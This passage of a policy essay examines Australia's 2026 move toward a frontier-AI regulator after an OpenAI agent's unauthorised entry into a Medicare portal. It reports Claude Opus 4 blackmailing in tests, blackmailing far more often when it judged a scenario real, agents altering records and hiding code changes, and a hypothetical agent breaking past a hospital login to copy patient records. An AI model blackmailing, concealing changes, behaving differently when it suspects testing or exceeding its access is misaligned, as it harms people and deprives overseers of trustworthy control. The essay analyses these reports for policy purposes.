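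The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the cases it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests. This makes it hard to dismiss the result as role-play, although a model's stated reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it acts. Suspicion of a test can also make good results misleading. Anthropic later declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it often recognised the scenarios as tests, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted.

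Charlton's figure was also a year old by July 2026. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests. But in newer simulations, its researchers found AI agents altering records and hiding a change to computer code.

Charlton described all three cases as systems "doing what we said, rather than what we meant". That description fits the boat well and the chess fairly well, but not the blackmail. When Anthropic's researchers explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, it still used them in 37% of trials. Clearer instructions reduced the blackmail but did not stop it, which makes this a more serious kind of failure than a badly chosen reward.

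### Whether the behaviour was still in the laboratory

In the same speech, Charlton said the time to get ahead of such behaviour was while it was "still confined to the testing lab". It had already occurred outside the lab on 18 June, almost three weeks earlier, when an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September, so Charlton could not have known about it. But he stated as fact that the behaviour was confined to the lab, when he could at most have said that nobody had reported it elsewhere.

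He also spoke of acting "while models are still in the lab". This was wrong given what he knew, because the public could already use models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 when Palisade tested them.

Straight after giving the 96% figure, Charlton made a separate, narrower statement that nobody had observed AI blackmail in the real world. Anthropic had said much the same in 2025 about its own models and those of other companies. The Medicare incident does not contradict this, because breaking into a portal is not blackmail. But the government took months to find out what an AI agent had done in one of its own systems, so blackmail could also have occurred without being observed.

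## From existing laws to a proposed AI safety regulator

The rules for AI companies that Albanese announced in November 2026 were the government's second attempt, and the first was broader. In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, such as hiring and health care, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to manage risks, test the systems and keep people in control of them, tell users when they were dealing with AI, and keep records for outside assessors.

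Husic left open how to turn the guardrails into law. Parliament could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework for existing regulators to apply, or pass a single AI Act. That November a Senate committee recommended a new economy-wide law for high-risk uses. Region (2026) reported that the government dropped the guardrails in 2025. The government also scrapped a promised advisory body of AI experts after spending almost $200,000 searching for members.

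The National AI Plan relied on sector regulators instead, on the view that existing agencies are already responsible for dealing with most harms from AI. For example, the consumer regulator handles cases where a shop's chatbot misleads customers. The Australian Government did not reply to the Senate committee until April 2026, when its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) confirmed that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

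### Charlton's case against a single regulator

Charlton defended this choice in May 2026 in his *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*. He said people often asked him and Ayres why Australia had no general AI law or central AI authority, and he gave two reasons.

One reason was that AI will affect every part of the economy, so a central authority would overlap with every other regulator. The central authority and an existing regulator might duplicate work, or the existing regulator might decide that AI was no longer its problem. He wanted each agency to deal with AI in its own field. His other reason was that AI rules go out of date quickly, as he had said when announcing the institute.

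The worry that a new regulator would duplicate existing ones is reasonable for uses of AI, since a privacy regulator should not be able to hand off every complaint that involves an algorithm to another body. The worry is weaker for the development of frontier models, where a new body would have had little to duplicate. No Australian sector regulator supervises how a company trains such a model, protects it from theft or checks its behaviour before release.

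The argument about speed applies more to detailed technical rules than to regulation in general. A law can impose a broad duty, such as managing serious risks, and leave a regulator to update the details. Australia's workplace safety laws work roughly like this.

Charlton also warned in the speech against moving unpredictably "from light touch to over-correction". A business that accepted his two reasons would not have expected the government to propose an AI regulator within six months. But he said only that the government had chosen not to legislate "up to this point", which left open the possibility of legislating later.

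### The July standards

The government's position began to change in July. In his speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese outlined national AI standards, a set of requirements for AI companies. Charlton promised new powers and tougher enforcement the same month, although at the AI Safety Forum he still defended leaving enforcement to existing regulators.

A week after Albanese's speech, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reported that the government's priorities for AI safety included consumer protection, a digital duty of care, privacy, workplace safety and a framework for automated decisions. All of these fit within existing fields of law or extend them.

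The government was already planning to ask more of AI companies before it learned of the Medicare incident in September, so the incident probably explains the speed and severity of the November plan better than the decision to have standards.

### The Medicare incident

On 18 June, the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public-facing government website, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI told the government in September and apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay. The information has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

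Albanese later called the direct consequences minor but said a similar breach elsewhere could be more serious. The delay was arguably worse than the intrusion, because for about three months the government could not check what else the agent had reached or look for the same weakness in other systems.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave evidence in October to a parliamentary committee on AI that had begun work in August. He said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop training a model if it used the internet in ways it should not. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

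Kwon's description suggests that the agent was still in training and not yet a product. If so, a safety test just before release would have come too late to prevent the breach, and a law that covered only released models would not have applied.

The committee, which has members from both main parties, sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such an expert might have told Australia about the breach in June, if OpenAI's staff had noticed it by then. The committee also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. That condition would give the government little leverage for now, because companies train their frontier models overseas.

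### The plan of 10 November

The government had asked its own agencies for a rapid review in September. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations, accepted them all and announced the new regulator. It has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

In accepting several of the recommendations, the government agreed only to consider taking action. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the review advised it to consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Albanese announced that reporting would be compulsory, but criminal law reform is still only an option.

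The most far-reaching suggestion is a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that a company would commit a crime if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Since 2024, Australia has had a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials.

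The regulator would enforce six duties on frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They include:

- keeping security controls in place at every stage of a model's development and use
- identifying and managing serious risks
- allowing independent evaluation of models
- telling the government rapidly about incidents, including misaligned behaviour.

White added in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would also have to keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. These frameworks describe which dangers a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them.

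Officials said the institute would carry out the independent assessments, which would be a large change from its present voluntary testing.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, manage serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents, so Albanese was generous in calling Australia a "first mover". The overlap could help Australia, because companies that already do this work for Europe will find it cheaper to comply. A dedicated regulator backed by a failure-to-prevent offence would be more unusual.

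The government set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, forecast its introduction in early 2027. The government does not appear to have published a draft bill by early December.

### One case under both sets of rules

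Suppose a company releases a frontier model in Australia. A customer asks an agent running on that model to compare waiting times at private hospitals. The agent can't find the figures for one hospital, so it gets past a login page and copies internal files, including some patient records.

| Question | Present law | November proposal | Not yet specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test the model? | The institute, if the company agrees | The institute, with the company obliged to allow it | Whether testing comes before release, how much access testers get, and whether a bad result can stop a release |
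| Who must report the break-in? | Mainly the hospital | The AI company as well, to the government | The deadline, when it starts to run, and whether the company must also tell the hospital |
| What penalty could the AI company face? | A criminal penalty, if prosecutors can prove intent and knowledge | Financial penalties for breaching its duties, and possibly new criminal offences | The amounts, the exact offences, and whether executives could be personally liable |

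Under present law, the organisation that suffered the breach has the main duties to report it. The hospital would have to tell the privacy regulator and its patients if serious harm was likely, but it can report only what it has noticed. The AI company may have much better records of what the agent did but no clear duty to hand them over, and the proposal would close much of this gap.

Prosecution would be difficult now because the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison, requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The customer wanted some waiting times, and the company's staff may have known nothing about the task. Tony Burke, the Minister for Cybersecurity, Home Affairs and the Arts, was referring to this kind of defence on 10 November when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the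 computer was loaded".

The Australian Government (2024) also set up the Cyber Incident Review Board by law. The board can study a serious cyber incident and recommend improvements, but its job is not to assign blame.

A failure-to-prevent offence would avoid the problem of intent. Prosecutors would ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps, such as testing how the model behaves when it reaches a login page, limiting what its agents can do and watching for intrusions. It would be hard to decide what counts as reasonable when even the leading companies can't reliably stop their models from misbehaving. A strict reading could make it risky to offer any capable agent in Australia, while a lenient one would excuse whatever the industry already does.

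Two further gaps affect who is covered. The government has not said how it will decide which models count as frontier AI. A threshold that is sensible in 2026 could soon cover dozens of firms, or miss a cheaper model that is just as good at breaking into computers. The duties would also apply only to companies operating in Australia, but an AI agent can enter an Australian system from anywhere.

### A reversal or an added layer

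In May Charlton argued against both a central AI authority and a single AI law, but in November the government proposed a dedicated AI regulator with its own legislation. This could mean that he lost the argument or changed his mind. Albanese announced the plan, and Burke and the defence minister, Richard Marles, also spoke in support of it. Charlton does not appear to have explained how the plan fits with what he said in May.

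The government may instead have added a layer of regulation for frontier companies and left the rest of its approach alone. Sector regulators would still deal with misleading chatbots and faulty medical devices, and Parliament is still extending the laws they enforce. In November the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), which would give online platforms a duty of care. Further privacy rules take effect on 10 December, according to Mills.

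This second reading fits the evidence better and matches Charlton's own division between everyday harms and frontier risks. The new body would not take over every regulator's work, the outcome he warned about.

But the plan is still a real change from Charlton's position in May. He did not say that frontier developers were an exception, and his argument that an AI law would quickly go out of date applies most strongly to them. The government now accepts that risk. It could reduce the risk by keeping the law general and letting the regulator set the technical requirements, but companies would then have less of the certainty he promised them.

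### The critics

The Greens have called the government's approach toothless. The government replies that the regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties", and the possible criminal offences would go further. That reply is reasonable on paper, but nobody can judge it without knowing the amounts. A fine that would ruin an Australian start-up might be a minor expense for OpenAI. A company that size would probably worry more about a power to keep its models off the Australian market, and the government has not said whether the regulator will have it.

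Information Age reported that several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted over the Medicare incident itself. When journalists asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. New offences would not help with this case, since Australia rarely makes criminal laws retrospective.

The opposition has pressed the government on copyright. Jonno Duniam, a Liberal senator and co-chair of the parliamentary committee, said Australian copyright holders must have control over how AI companies use their work and be paid for it. The government also wants developers to pay, so the two sides disagree mostly about when and how. In a separate dispute over the committee's independence in October, critics accused the government of vetting the committee's letter and one senator worried about interference,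 according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

The committee's final report in November contained more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It supported a safety regulator and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It also recommended a way for creators to claim payment, with penalties for companies that don't comply. The government has not yet responded.

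The most practical criticism came from ACS, which asked the government to set clear requirements for the skills of the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive asked. Defending government networks takes different skills from finding out what a frontier model will do when given tools and a goal, so the question would remain even if the agencies overseeing Australia's cyber security were among the best in the world, as Marles said on the day of the announcement.

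ACS's question is hard to answer on the institute's present budget. The institute would have to assess every frontier company's models, probably several times a year, and its findings could lead to penalties that a company would challenge in court. This work would need more staff and computing power than occasional research, and methods that can withstand a court challenge. The government has announced no extra money for it.

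The new role could also make companies less willing to share information with the institute. They now do so voluntarily, knowing that it can't punish them. Once its findings can reach a regulator, their lawyers may advise them to hand over only what the law requires. The government can limit this loss by giving the institute strong rights of access to information in the legislation.
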